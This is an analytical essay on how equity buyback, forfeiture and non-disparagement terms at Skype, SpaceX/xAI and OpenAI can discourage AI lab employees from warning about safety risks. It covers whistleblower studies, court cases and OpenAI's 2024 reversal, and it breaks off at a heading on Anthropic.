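Most of the effect was temporary. In the third year after the grant, departures rose by as much as they had fallen over the previous three years, which suggests that people had mainly been waiting to collect their options. The 2014 working-paper version of *The Option To Quit* found a larger effect at market leaders, which probably include the leading AI companies.

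Gong, Zhang and Zhou (2026) followed individual employees in *Retention Effects of Employee Stock Options*. Shortly after a vesting date, option holders quit at a rate 88% to 239% higher than usual. The options delayed departures by an estimated three to five months, and by longer when the unexercised options were worth more.

A delay of a few months is short in most careers, but an AI company could release a new model in that time, and a warning held back until then may come too late to affect the release. Neither study measured whether employees spoke up, however. Some of the people who waited would have left quietly anyway, and others may have used the time to raise their concerns internally.

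### From accounting fraud to AI safety

Unlike an accountant who finds evidence of a past fraud, an AI researcher may be worried about a decision that breaks no law and a disaster that may never come. In that case she probably can't claim a reward for speaking, and she doesn't risk prosecution by staying quiet. Fraud whistleblowers had both of these reasons to speak, and avoiding legal liability seems to have mattered in 35% of the cases with named employees in Dyck and colleagues' study.

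The effect of a warning on the share price is also harder to predict. When a fraud is exposed, investors learn that past profits were false. They may learn nothing new from a warning about catastrophic risk, and some might even take it as a sign that the technology is powerful. Employees who own shares may therefore have less financial reason to stay quiet than those in the fraud studies, unless the warning is likely to bring a lawsuit, a delayed release or new regulation. The fear of forfeiting equity applies more directly to AI lab staff, because a company can punish a warning that investors ignore, and a forfeiture clause can intimidate people even if no court would enforce it.

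Posner quotes Call and colleagues on motives other than money, including personal integrity and the wish to prevent public harm. These motives are likely to be unusually strong among safety staff, many of whom took the job because they were worried about AI. They may be harder to buy off than the average employee in the fraud studies. But strong views can also keep someone at a lab if she believes she can do more good there than as a critic. Outsiders can't tell whether she is staying quiet for that reason or to protect her shares.

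Thoughtful people disagree about how dangerous AI is, so an employee with millions of dollars in stock may find the reassuring arguments a little more convincing than she otherwise would. This is less likely with fraud, since few employees could persuade themselves that a fake invoice was real. She wouldn't feel silenced, and no change to her contract would make her speak. Jacob Coxon was addressing this kind of concern about financial bias when he said he had nothing left to gain from Anthropic's valuation.

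Finally, the sums are much larger at Anthropic. Dyck and colleagues put a company in the top quarter if its average holding was at least $6,699. EconoTimes' rough average for Anthropic staff, $43.9 million, is more than 6,000 times as much. The pressure to stay quiet may not grow in proportion. Someone who has already sold $5 million of stock can afford to lose the rest, and may feel freer to speak than an office worker with a mortgage and a few thousand dollars in options.

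## Skype and SpaceX: contracts that let a company take back vested shares

An employee who exercises options before the 90-day deadline can still lose the shares if the company has a right to repurchase them. At Skype, the internet calling company, this right made vested options worthless to anyone who resigned. SpaceX had a milder version for people who resigned and a much harsher one for people it dismissed for cause.

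### How Skype's vested options became worthless

In 2009 investors led by the private equity firm Silver Lake bought Skype from eBay. Yee Lee joined as a product manager in March 2010 and resigned a little over a year later, before Microsoft completed its $8.5 billion purchase of Skype. His options vested over five years, so he had earned about a fifth of them. In *How employees get screwed in private equity deals*, Lee (2011) described a letter in which a Skype lawyer told him his options had "no financial value".

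Lee also posted his contract, Skype's *Stock Option Grant Agreement* (2011). It gave him 750 options with a strike price of $255.52, and most of it looks routine. The term that cost him his options was in the last part of section 12, which worked like this:

1. Until an IPO, Skype would issue any shares he bought to a "Management Partnership", which would hold them on his behalf.
2. If the company was going to buy back his shares when he left, he had to exercise his vested options.
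3. The buyback then followed the partnership's own agreement, which was a separate document.

Section 12 doesn't specify the buyback price or when a buyback is allowed. The investors could pay the price set when the options were granted, according to *Skype's latest stock option mess*, a report from the technology site GigaOm. Lee wrote that the buyback right covered anyone who resigned or was fired for cause.

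With about 150 vested options, the sums are simple:

- **Lee pays to exercise:** 150 × $255.52 = $38,328
- **Skype pays for the shares:** 150 × $255.52 = $38,328
- **Lee's gain:** $0

Under Skype's terms, Lee would have gained nothing, whatever the shares' market value. At a hypothetical $800 per share, a standard option agreement would have left him with a gain of $81,672 before tax.

Lee had worked at Silicon Valley technology companies for more than 15 years and founded startups, and he still missed the clause. But he had signed it, as *Skype's stock situation* (Primack, 2011) pointed out, and he was not making a legal claim. In a news report quoted in the Hacker News thread *Skype options turn out to be worthless* (TWAndrews, 2011), Skype's spokesman defended the clause as a way to retain good people, saying, "You've got to be in it to win it." The investor Fred Wilson doubted that such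 clauses work. In *You Got To Be In It To Win It*, he recalled that employees who understood the deal had a reason to leave, because they didn't trust their equity ever to pay out.

Skype's clause penalised people for resigning, whatever they said afterwards. It may have made Lee freer to criticise the company, since he had no equity left to lose. SpaceX had more room to pressure former staff, because it had six months to decide whether to take back their shares.

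### SpaceX's buyback right and its rules for share sales

In March 2024 TechCrunch reported that SpaceX could buy back vested shares within six months of an employee's departure, pay nothing for them if it had fired the person for cause, and exclude people from its share sales for alleged dishonesty. SpaceX did not respond to TechCrunch's questions. When the company later filed to list its shares, it published the contract that gives it the first two powers, the *Amended & Restated 2015 Equity Incentive Plan*.

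Nora, the hypothetical researcher who paid $90,000 for shares now worth $1.2 million, would fare very differently under these contracts:

| Contract and departure | Company pays Nora | Her gain or loss before tax |
|---|---:|---:|
| No repurchase right | Nothing; she keeps the shares | +$1.11 million on paper |
| Skype, after resigning | $90,000 | $0 |
| SpaceX, after resigning | $1.2 million | +$1.11 million |
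| SpaceX, after dismissal for cause | $0 | −$90,000 |

A SpaceX employee whose shares were bought back after she resigned would receive their fair market value, as determined by the board, but would miss any later growth. SpaceX was worth $180 billion in December 2023, according to TechCrunch, and by April 2026 it was seeking a valuation of more than $2 trillion in its IPO, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Moves Up Vesting Schedule for Employee Shares Before IPO* (2026). Part of the increase came from acquiring another company, but an employee whose shares were bought back at the 2023 valuation would still have missed a large gain.

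The $0 price is a much more direct threat to someone who leaks information. SpaceX's definition of cause includes unauthorized disclosure of confidential information, and the company decides "in its sole discretion" whether a dismissal was for cause. Exercising options early would not protect a dismissed employee, because SpaceX can buy back shares she already owns. Someone who resigned first and criticised the company later would be safer, since the $0 price applies only when SpaceX ended the job for cause.

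The contract documents also conflict. The form option agreement sets the price at $0 after dismissal for cause, but the plan sets the price for vested shares at fair market value and makes no exception for cause. The plan controls when the two conflict, so a dismissed employee could argue that SpaceX owed her fair market value for her vested shares. SpaceX could reply that the board has the power to interpret the plan and that its good-faith decisions are final.

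TechCrunch found that SpaceX could bar current and former employees from tender offers, without dismissing them, for "an act of dishonesty against the company" or for breaking written company policies. These sales, generally held twice a year, were the main way to turn shares into cash. The option agreement ruled out most other sales, since SpaceX did not intend to approve sales through brokers or to buyers it considered "unfriendly".

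This was probably the easiest of the three powers to use against a critic, because a company can call an accusation dishonest or find that an interview broke its media policy. TechCrunch did not report that SpaceX had excluded anyone for criticism. Its evidence that the terms frightened people came from unnamed sources, including a former employee who said they "keep everyone under their control". The same person said SpaceX also pressed departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements. Mary Russell, a lawyer who specialises in stock options, told TechCrunch that both the exclusion and a right to buy vested shares from people who had done nothing wrong were unusual.

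### xAI staff and the public listing

SpaceX acquired xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and maker of the chatbot Grok, in February 2026, but the buyback terms in SpaceX's 2015 plan did not automatically extend to xAI's staff. SpaceX's *Form S-8 Registration Statement* (2026) lists outstanding awards covering about 34.7 million SpaceX shares under xAI's own two equity plans, and any right to buy back those shares had to come from those plans. xAI employees also could not have received grants under SpaceX's 2015 plan after the acquisition, because SpaceX stopped making them when a new plan replaced it in December 2024.

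The tender offer rules were separate from the 2015 plan. SpaceX could have applied them to xAI staff who held SpaceX shares, but only in a sale during the four months before SpaceX went public.

SpaceX's IPO in June 2026 ended the 2015 plan's repurchase right, including the $0 buyback. It also made exclusion from tender offers much less important, though not immediately, because about 95% of SpaceX's shares were still locked up in July (Gerut, 2026, *Elon Musk can't sell a single SpaceX share for a year*).

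Holders can still lose unexercised options. When SpaceX listed, employees and former employees held options on about 83.5 million shares under the 2015 plan. These options expire if the company dismisses the holder for cause. People who leave for other reasons have 60 days to exercise, a month less than usual. But once staff are free to trade, they can exercise their options and sell the shares immediately.

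### Devin Kim's suit against xAI and SpaceX

Devin Kim, an engineer who joined xAI in April 2024, sued xAI and SpaceX in a California court on June 9, 2026, three days before the listing. *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), written by his lawyers at Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, alleges that xAI fired him for raising safety concerns about Grok.

Kim says he began warning colleagues and managers in January 2025 that Grok could help people make bombs or biological weapons. In July he proposed stronger tests for biological risk and training Grok to refuse dangerous questions. He also studied racial and political bias in the model, and in August he sent a report on discrimination to xAI's legal department. He says his supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, told him that "AI safety is useless".

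Kim briefed Musk on the bias project on Friday, September 12, 2025, and planned to present it to company leaders the next week. Ba fired him the following Monday, saying the project was "not working out". According to Kim, xAI's safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, objected and later told him that Ba kept changing his reason for the firing. Hendrycks may be an important witness, but he isn't neutral, because he co-founded the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that Kim now leads as president.

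Two of the suit's five claims rely on California's whistleblower laws. The others allege wrongful dismissal, unfair competition and a breach of the duty of good faith that California law implies in contracts. Kim seeks lost pay and benefits, damages for emotional distress and punitive damages.

Only the good-faith claim concerns equity. In it, Kim alleges that xAI fired him "in part to prevent the vesting of his equity compensation". He doesn't give a number of shares. He also doesn't allege that either company cancelled or bought back vested equity, so the suit doesn't test SpaceX's repurchase terms.

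This claim may be hard to win. In *Guz v. Bechtel* (2000), the California Supreme Court suggested that an employer could breach the duty of good faith by firing someone to avoid paying compensation they had already earned, but employees usually have not yet earned their unvested equity. Kim has a simpler way to seek the same money. If he proves retaliation, he can seek the lost equity as part of his damages.

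For his whistleblower claims, Kim needs to have had reasonable cause to believe that he was reporting a violation, but he doesn't have to prove that Grok broke the law. His lawyers cite a federal ban on giving weapons instructions to someone known to intend violence, along with consumer protection and discrimination rules. xAI fired him before California's protection for AI safety reports took effect, so he relies on older laws that cover employees generally.

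Neither company immediately replied to requests for comment, according to *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (Claims Journal, 2026). Kim repeated his allegations at a New York City Council hearing in October. *xAI Safety* (Kang, 2026) reported that when a SpaceX government relations manager was asked about the firing at the hearing, she said she did not know about it. The council's speaker later told reporters that she believed the manager was lying. No court appears to have ruled on Kim's allegations.

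Kim's case is evidence of a different kind of pressure than a buyback creates. He raised his concerns inside the company and lost his job and his unvested equity. He has since criticised xAI publicly under his own name, including in court.

### Delaware's support for forfeiture

SpaceX's 2015 plan is governed by Delaware law, which has become favourable to companies that take back equity. In *Cantor Fitzgerald v. Ainslie* (January 2024), six former partners of a financial firm sued for money the firm had withheld because they had joined competitors. Their partnership agreement spread part of what they were due over four years and cancelled the remaining payments if they competed. A lower court found this condition unreasonable and refused to enforce it, but the Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision.

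The court distinguished forfeiture clauses from ordinary non-competes, which can prevent someone from working if a judge enforces them. Under the Cantor agreement, the partners could work wherever they liked if they accepted the financial loss. The court therefore held that judges should enforce forfeiture clauses without asking whether they are reasonable, unless there is unconscionability, bad faith or another extraordinary circumstance.

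The partners were sophisticated, and the statute governing their partnership gave them unusual freedom to write their own terms. But in *LKQ v. Rutledge* (December 2024), the same court extended the rule to an ordinary corporation and a plant manager. Robert Rutledge had received restricted stock units from LKQ, a car parts company, under agreements that required him to give up the stock or its proceeds if he joined a competitor within nine months of leaving. He joined one within days. Under the ruling, a company can use a forfeiture clause to recover stock it has already delivered, or the proceeds if the employee has sold it.

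Some contracts penalise criticism of the company, which was not at issue in either decision. *TikTok shareholders who make any 'disparaging statement' ...* (Sternlicht, 2024) reports that current and former TikTok employees risked losing all their stock if they disparaged the company. OpenAI's contracts also allowed it to cancel vested equity, though the company backed down before a court tested them.

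There is a fairly strong argument that Delaware's reasoning covers such clauses. A former employee who would lose her shares for criticising the company remains free to speak, just as Rutledge was free to work for a competitor. She also accepted the condition when she took the stock. Courts have traditionally been more suspicious of non-competes than of non-disparagement clauses, so it would be odd for them to scrutinise forfeiture for criticism more closely than forfeiture for competition.

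But a former employee who joins a competitor has a new salary to offset the loss, while one who criticises the company may earn nothing by doing so. A critic's silence can also harm people who never agreed to the contract. A judge might find an extraordinary circumstance if a company used forfeiture to conceal a danger, or bad faith if it interpreted "disparagement" too broadly in order to cover an accurate warning. A clause that penalised reports to regulators would also conflict with whistleblower laws, which the judges did not consider in either case.

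A Delaware court would probably enforce a clear clause against someone who merely insulted the company's managers. It is much harder to predict how the court would treat a researcher who accurately described a safety failure, and she would have to risk her shares to get a ruling.

### California's limits

California, by contrast, voids contracts that restrain people from a lawful profession, trade or business, under section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code. In *Muggill v. Reuben H. Donnelley* (1965), the state's Supreme Court applied this rule to a company that had stopped paying a retired employee's pension because he joined a competitor. It held the forfeiture invalid even though nobody had barred him from working. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the court refused to make an exception for narrow restraints.

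Section 16600 gives a critic only limited help, because it protects work rather than speech. She might be able to use it if the clause kept her out of a job, such as one writing about AI companies for a watchdog.

Wage law may protect an employee's vested stock. California employers can't take back wages they have paid. In *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), the California Supreme Court allowed a company to cancel a stockbroker's restricted stock when he resigned before it vested, because he hadn't finished earning it. An employee whose stock has vested can argue that she has earned it and that the company is taking back her pay.

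The argument is weaker for options. In *IBM v. Bajorek* (1999), a federal appeals court held that stock options were not wages under California law. IBM was trying to recover more than $900,000 in option profits from a former employee who had joined a competitor. The court also relied on an exception for narrow restraints that *Edwards* later rejected, but *Edwards* did not address whether options were wages. An employee in Lee's position would have trouble using wage law against a buyback at the strike price. Someone whose company took back shares from restricted stock units for $0 would have a better case.

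A company might try to avoid these rules by choosing another state's law, as Skype did with New York and SpaceX with Delaware. Section 925 of California's Labor Code limits this for contracts made, changed or extended since 2017. An employer can't require someone who mainly lives and works in California to give up the protection of the state's law as a condition of employment, and an employee who has signed such a term can ask a court to void it. Delaware judges also don't always apply Delaware law when a contract chooses it. In *Ascension Insurance Holdings v. Underwood* (2015), one applied California law to a California employee's non-compete.

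Companies can still argue that a stock grant was optional and therefore not a condition of employment. Section 925 also makes an exception for employees whose own lawyers negotiated the choice of law or the place where disputes are heard. Lee advised people joining companies like Skype to hire a lawyer before signing. That is still good advice, but a California employee whose lawyer negotiates the choice-of-law or venue clause may lose the right to void it.

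## OpenAI's threat to cancel vested equity and its reversal

OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and told them that their vested equity depended on signing. By contrast, Skype's clause penalised people for resigning, and SpaceX applied its harshest terms to people it fired. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024) made OpenAI's practice public on May 17, 2024. Five days later Vox, the news site Piper wrote for, published the documents. Staff then held profit participation units (PPUs) in OpenAI, which was valued at $86 billion in their most recent share sale, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024).

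### How the exit documents worked

The threat depended on three documents. One was the agreement governing Aestas, a holding company for staff equity, which Vox obtained as OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023). The others were a letter and a General Release that OpenAI (2024) gave to people as they left. Together they worked like this:

1. On the employee's last day, her units stopped vesting. The letter gave her 60 days to sign a release of claims if she wanted to keep the units she had already earned.
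2. OpenAI sent her the release, which became void if she didn't sign it within seven days.
3. If the 60 days passed without a signature, she lost all her units, backdated to her last day.
4. If she signed, she kept the units and promised not to disparage OpenAI or reveal the terms of the release. Neither promise had an end date.
5. If she later broke a promise, OpenAI could recover the units and its legal fees.

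Signing therefore removed the risk that she would lose her equity by missing a deadline, but she could still lose it by giving a critical interview at any time in her life.

The Aestas agreement required only "a general release of claims", which is a promise not to sue. The non-disparagement clause was in the release itself, which staff typically saw only once they were leaving. It covered disparaging statements to any third party made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", with no exception for true statements. Signers could still give information to government agencies, but they gave up any money they might receive as a result. They could discuss the terms only with their lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family, so they couldn't tell a journalist why they wouldn't comment.

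Vox found the seven-day limit in two cases. When one employee asked for another week, a company representative replied that the employee had to sign the release within seven days. Another employee asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing could affect their equity. "That's true for everyone, and we're just doing things by the book," the representative wrote. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

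The seven-day deadline was also much shorter than the 60 days in the Aestas agreement. An employee who let the first draft expire still had more than seven weeks left, but she needed OpenAI to send another draft or accept one of her own. OpenAI seems to have given extensions to people who insisted. The deadline was a further problem for workers aged 40 or over, because the release included a waiver of age discrimination claims, and federal law gives them at least 21 days to consider such a waiver.

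The Aestas agreement gave the company other ways to take units back. One clause mainly covered people removed for cause, or because the company decided in good faith that their continued membership in Aestas would be "materially adverse" to its interests. A researcher whose warnings scared off customers might fit the second ground. The clause would have been harder to use against someone who had already resigned, because she was no longer a member the company could remove. Vox described the clause too broadly when it wrote that OpenAI could reduce any terminated employee's vested equity to zero.

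OpenAI also had the right to buy back a former employee's units at fair market value at any time, even if the person had resigned. SpaceX had only six months to decide whether to buy.

### Control over share sales

One former employee declined to sign the first release and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped telling him it could cancel his units and instead warned him that without a signature "you will not be eligible to participate in future tender events". The Aestas agreement supported this threat by letting the company choose who could sell in a tender offer, how much and at what price.

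PPUs had no practical market outside tender offers. A former employee shut out of every offer would still own units worth millions on paper, but might have to wait years for an IPO or another way to sell them. OpenAI could also truthfully say that it had never taken anyone's equity.

The threat of exclusion from tender offers was harder to challenge in court than the threat of cancellation. Someone whose vested units are cancelled can argue that the company took her property, but someone left out of a tender offer has lost only a chance to sell, which the contract never guaranteed. She would probably have to show that the company used its discretion in bad faith.

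CNBC (2024) reported in June that current and former staff had become increasingly worried about their ability to sell their OpenAI equity. CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) reported that former employees had already been limited to selling $2 million each in at least two tender offers, compared with $10 million for current employees. At those limits, a former employee with $8 million of vested units would have needed four tenders to sell what a current employee could sell in one. Former staff also usually had to wait months longer to sell.

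### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time it built artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He refused to sign the release, even though he stood to lose vested equity that he estimated at about $1.7 million, roughly 85% of his family's net worth.

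He expected to lose the units, but OpenAI's later promise not to cancel vested equity covered people who hadn't signed, so his refusal did not cost him the $1.7 million. Losing the units could easily have cost him more than that, because OpenAI's valuation rose to about $500 billion by October 2025. A $1.7 million stake that grew at the same rate would have been worth nearly $10 million, although new shares issued to investors would have reduced that.

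Kokotajlo hadn't signed the release, so he could also talk about it, while those who had signed had promised to keep its terms secret. He still couldn't reveal OpenAI's confidential information, because of an agreement he signed when he joined.

His case shows that someone with a great deal to lose may still speak out, but Vox reported that most former employees gave in to the pressure.

### Whether OpenAI could have enforced the release

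A contract normally requires consideration, meaning that each side gives the other something of value. In the release, the only thing OpenAI offered the employee for her silence was that she could keep her vested units. If she already owned them, OpenAI was promising only what it already owed her, and courts don't usually accept such a promise as consideration for a new obligation.

OpenAI could have replied that the units were never unconditionally hers, because she had accepted the release requirement when she took the equity. This is a reasonable defence of the release of claims, but a much weaker one of the non-disparagement clause. Under the Aestas agreement, the release covered matters up to the employee's departure and could not reduce her rights over later events. OpenAI would have had to argue that it could add a lifelong ban on criticism because the agreement required the release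 to be in "form and substance acceptable to the Company".

An employee could have signed an ordinary release of claims, without a non-disparagement clause, and sent it to OpenAI within 60 days. She could then have argued that she had met the condition for keeping her units.

OpenAI might have had a better chance in Delaware. California law governed the release, but Aestas was a Delaware company, and *Cantor Fitzgerald v. Ainslie* had recently made forfeiture conditions in partnership agreements easier to enforce there. OpenAI could have cancelled the units under the Aestas agreement and left the former employee to sue. Even then, it would have needed to show that she had not provided the kind of release the agreement required.

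The release could deter former employees from speaking even if OpenAI would probably have lost a dispute over it. Suppose an employee with $1.7 million at stake thought the company had a one-in-five chance of winning. Speaking would cost her $340,000 on average, before legal fees, and would probably earn her nothing. The release sent disputes to private arbitration, where the loser generally had to pay the winner's lawyers. One employee's victory would not have set a precedent for others, who might never have heard about it. Employees also had no easy way to find out whether anyone had refused to sign and kept their units.

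### OpenAI's answers

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on May 18. "Vested equity is vested equity, full stop," he wrote. He said the company had never clawed back anyone's vested equity, and that he hadn't known about the provision.

No former employee seems to have publicly reported having units cancelled, and none of the documents Vox published contradicts Altman's claim that OpenAI never cancelled any. OpenAI later said it hadn't taken equity away "even when people didn't sign the departure documents". If so, it chose not to apply the Aestas agreement, under which the units of anyone who missed the deadline "shall be cancelled". But the lack of cancellations is weak evidence that the threat was harmless, because if nearly everyone signs and keeps quiet, the company has almost nobody to punish.

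Altman's denial that he knew about the terms is harder to assess. He signed the Aestas agreement in three places, but chief executives do sign long legal documents without reading every clause. His signatures therefore show that he approved the terms but don't prove that he knew about them.

Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, is harder to defend. He told staff that the provision had existed since 2019 and that "the team did catch this ~month ago". But he had signed the exit letter himself, which stated the 60-day condition in one plain sentence. As late as April 29, around the time Kwon said the team noticed the problem, chief operating officer Brad Lightcap signed a release that offered vested units in return for silence. When Vox asked how the clauses had got into the Aestas agreement without Altman's knowledge, OpenAI did not directly answer.

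Altman's first promise clearly protected people who refused to sign, but those who had already signed and were worried had to contact him, and he said only that "we'll fix that too". OpenAI addressed this on May 23, when it told former employees in a message that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing a majority of former staff from the non-disparagement clause and would remove it from its standard exit documents.

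The exception was for mutual clauses, in which OpenAI had also promised not to disparage the employee. Senior employees are the most likely to have negotiated mutual clauses, so the exception may have covered some of the people with the most information to disclose.

Several former employees confirmed that they had received the message. One noticed that it lifted the ban on criticism but perhaps not the duty to keep the clause secret, so they asked the company for permission before mentioning the clause. Others may have stayed quiet because they weren't sure they were allowed to speak. The message also may not have been binding, because the release could be amended only in writing signed by both sides. Even so, a former employee who relied on it to speak out would have had a strong argument that OpenAI had given up its right to enforce the clause.

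OpenAI still controlled share sales after its May promises. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically "been eligible to sell at the same price regardless of where they work". That was misleading at best, because CNBC later reported that OpenAI had excluded former employees who worked for competitors from its tender offers. OpenAI ended that exclusion in June 2024, along with the lower sales limit for former staff.

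| Power in the Aestas agreement | OpenAI's promise in 2024 | What the promise left open |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel units if a leaver doesn't sign a release | No cancellation of vested units, signed or not | Whether future equity contracts would contain the same protection |
| Cancel units after removing someone for cause or as "materially adverse" | No specific promise about this clause | Whether the general promise covers people fired later |
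| Buy back units at fair market value | OpenAI won't enforce this and will revise its documents | Little, if the company made the revisions |
| Choose who may sell in a tender offer | Equal sales limits for current and former staff | Current staff sell first if there aren't enough buyers |

The June policy was an improvement, but CNBC's account of it includes no promise to let critics take part. Equal limits would make it harder for OpenAI to single someone out without breaking the policy it published to staff.

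### The Right to Warn letter

On June 4, 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, computer scientists known for their foundational work on machine learning, endorsed the letter, according to SiliconANGLE's *In public letter, former OpenAI researchers urge increased transparency on AI risks* (2024).

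The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal conduct, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

1. Don't make or enforce agreements that ban criticism about risks, and don't punish such criticism by interfering with vested financial benefits.
2. Create an anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
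3. Let staff raise concerns about risks publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Don't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The first demand went further than the promises OpenAI made in May, because "interfering with" a benefit would include keeping a critic out of a tender offer. OpenAI changed its tender rules within three weeks of the letter, although staff had already been pressing for the change.

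All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously, twelve days after the company renounced its threat to cancel vested equity. They could still lose their jobs and unvested equity, which the company's May promises did not protect.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that debate was important, and already had an anonymous hotline. A company-run hotline meets only part of the second demand, because the signatories also wanted staff to be able to reach outsiders.

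Platformer complained that the signatories accused OpenAI of recklessness without giving many details. The signatories could answer that their confidentiality agreements prevented them from giving more. But the lack of detail left readers with little evidence for judging how serious the problems were, and it made the fourth demand the most important of the four.

The fourth demand is the hardest for a company to accept because an employee would decide for herself when the internal channels had failed, and a mistake could expose security weaknesses or help a competitor. Managers might respond by telling safety staff less. But a company that alone decides what counts as a leak can use the rule against people it finds troublesome.

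OpenAI's dismissal of the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 shows how hard it can be to distinguish leaking from normal discussion with outsiders. The company said he had leaked information. He said he had discussed his ideas with outside researchers, as was normal at OpenAI. In *OpenAI #8*, the commentator thezvi argued that if this account was true, OpenAI had looked for a reason to fire him and found nothing, and that a policy of firing people for discussing non-confidential safety matters with outside colleagues would be even worse.

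The letter asked companies to act voluntarily. Others sought government action through a complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission about OpenAI's agreements and, later, a whistleblower bill in Congress.

### OpenAI's equity terms since 2024

The new tender rules had their first large test in December 2024, when the Japanese investor SoftBank offered to buy staff shares at $210 each. Fortune reported a limit of $10 million per seller, five times what former employees had been able to sell in some earlier tenders. Current employees still had priority if sellers offered more shares than SoftBank would buy.

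The next sale, in October 2025, was much larger. More than 600 current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares, according to Augment's *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender* (2026). They averaged at most $11 million each, but about 75 people sold the maximum of $30 million, together making up roughly a third of the total. OpenAI's $7 billion buyback in August 2026 was also open to former employees.

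These sales weaken the threat because former employees who took part have money that the company can't easily reach, and current employees can sell before they resign and speak out. But each sale also shows those who still hold shares how much the next one could be worth. Newsquawk's *OpenAI reportedly buys back USD 7bln of employee shares* notes that such tenders usually price shares near the company's latest funding round, so anyone who misses one may lose a chance to sell at close to full value.

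OpenAI's June 2024 policy didn't mention "donation rounds", which let staff give vested equity to charity and receive a tax benefit. These rounds had often excluded former employees. Feedbagel's *OpenAI Allows Employees to Donate Equity to Charity After Policy Change* reported that the company later opened a round to former staff with eligible shares.

Dropping the vesting cliff lets people who leave soon after joining keep some equity. Walker saw the change as a way to compete for engineers, and there is no sign that OpenAI made it to help critics. The change also means that almost everyone who leaves has some vested equity that a forfeiture clause could threaten.

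In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit company into a public benefit corporation, a business whose directors must consider a public purpose as well as profit. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records the change, which the state reviewed because a nonprofit controls the company. Earlier that year, Altman had told staff that everyone would have stock under the new structure instead of profit-capped units. OpenAI does not appear to have published the terms of the conversion, so outsiders can't check whether the new stock agreements keep any of the old cancellation or buyback rights.

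OpenAI's current separation agreement isn't public. The best available evidence of its terms is the company's 2024 promise to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard documents. Since then, no former employee seems to have reported that OpenAI demanded silence in return for vested equity, and the subject now attracts enough attention that a return to the old practice would probably leak.

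Former employees who miss a tender offer still can't simply find their own buyer, because OpenAI continues to restrict private transfers of its shares.

### Whether former staff now speak freely

Former employees have criticised OpenAI repeatedly since the reversal. In August 2024 Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that resignations had cut the staff working on AGI safety from about 30 to 16. In April 2025 a group that included former employees published *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to oppose the company's original restructuring plan.

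David Robinson resigned in 2026 after three and a half years at OpenAI, where he led the writing of safety reports for 12 product launches. In an essay in *The Atlantic* on October 3, he wrote that AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough", according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He objected to OpenAI's habit of releasing systems and fixing problems as they appear, which he said "guarantees periodic failures". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quoted his warning that failures were getting larger as systems became more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices.

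Robinson's case is a better test of the new terms than Jacob Coxon's, because Coxon left Anthropic before any of his equity there had vested. Someone who stays three and a half years on a standard four-year vesting schedule has earned seven-eighths of their first grant. The essay would probably have breached the old non-disparagement clause, since it criticised the company in a national magazine.

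But Robinson doesn't seem to have discussed his equity publicly. He may have been willing to publish his essay because he trusted OpenAI's promise, because he had sold enough shares in earlier tender offers not to worry, or because he decided that the warning was worth the risk. Only the first explanation would show that the reversal made a difference to him.

People also criticised OpenAI under the old terms. When he resigned in May 2024, Jan Leike, who co-led its team on controlling very advanced AI, wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat". His post and Kokotajlo's refusal came before the company released anyone from those terms, so later criticism can't by itself prove that the threat has gone. It would help to know what share of departing safety staff spoke publicly before and after the change, but nobody seems to have counted.

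The former employee who asked for permission to discuss the non-disparagement clause provides more direct evidence. They kept quiet about the clause while they thought it applied and spoke about it once OpenAI agreed. The agreement therefore suppressed at least some speech, although that speech was about the contract itself and not a danger from AI.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026 for allegedly sharing confidential material with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). The researchers dispute OpenAI's reason for dismissing them.

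What happened to their vested equity isn't publicly known. Under the Aestas agreement, OpenAI could have cancelled the equity if it had removed them for cause, and the 2024 promises didn't specifically rule that out. If they keep their shares and can sell them in the next tender offer, that would be stronger evidence that OpenAI has abandoned the threat than another critical essay from someone who resigned.

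## Anthropic and Google DeepMind: silence clauses without a threat to vested equity

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also asked some staff to promise not to criticise them, but nobody seems to have reported that either company threatened vested equity to get the promise. Anthropic attached it to severance pay, and DeepMind put it in employment contracts.

### Anthropic's severance agreements

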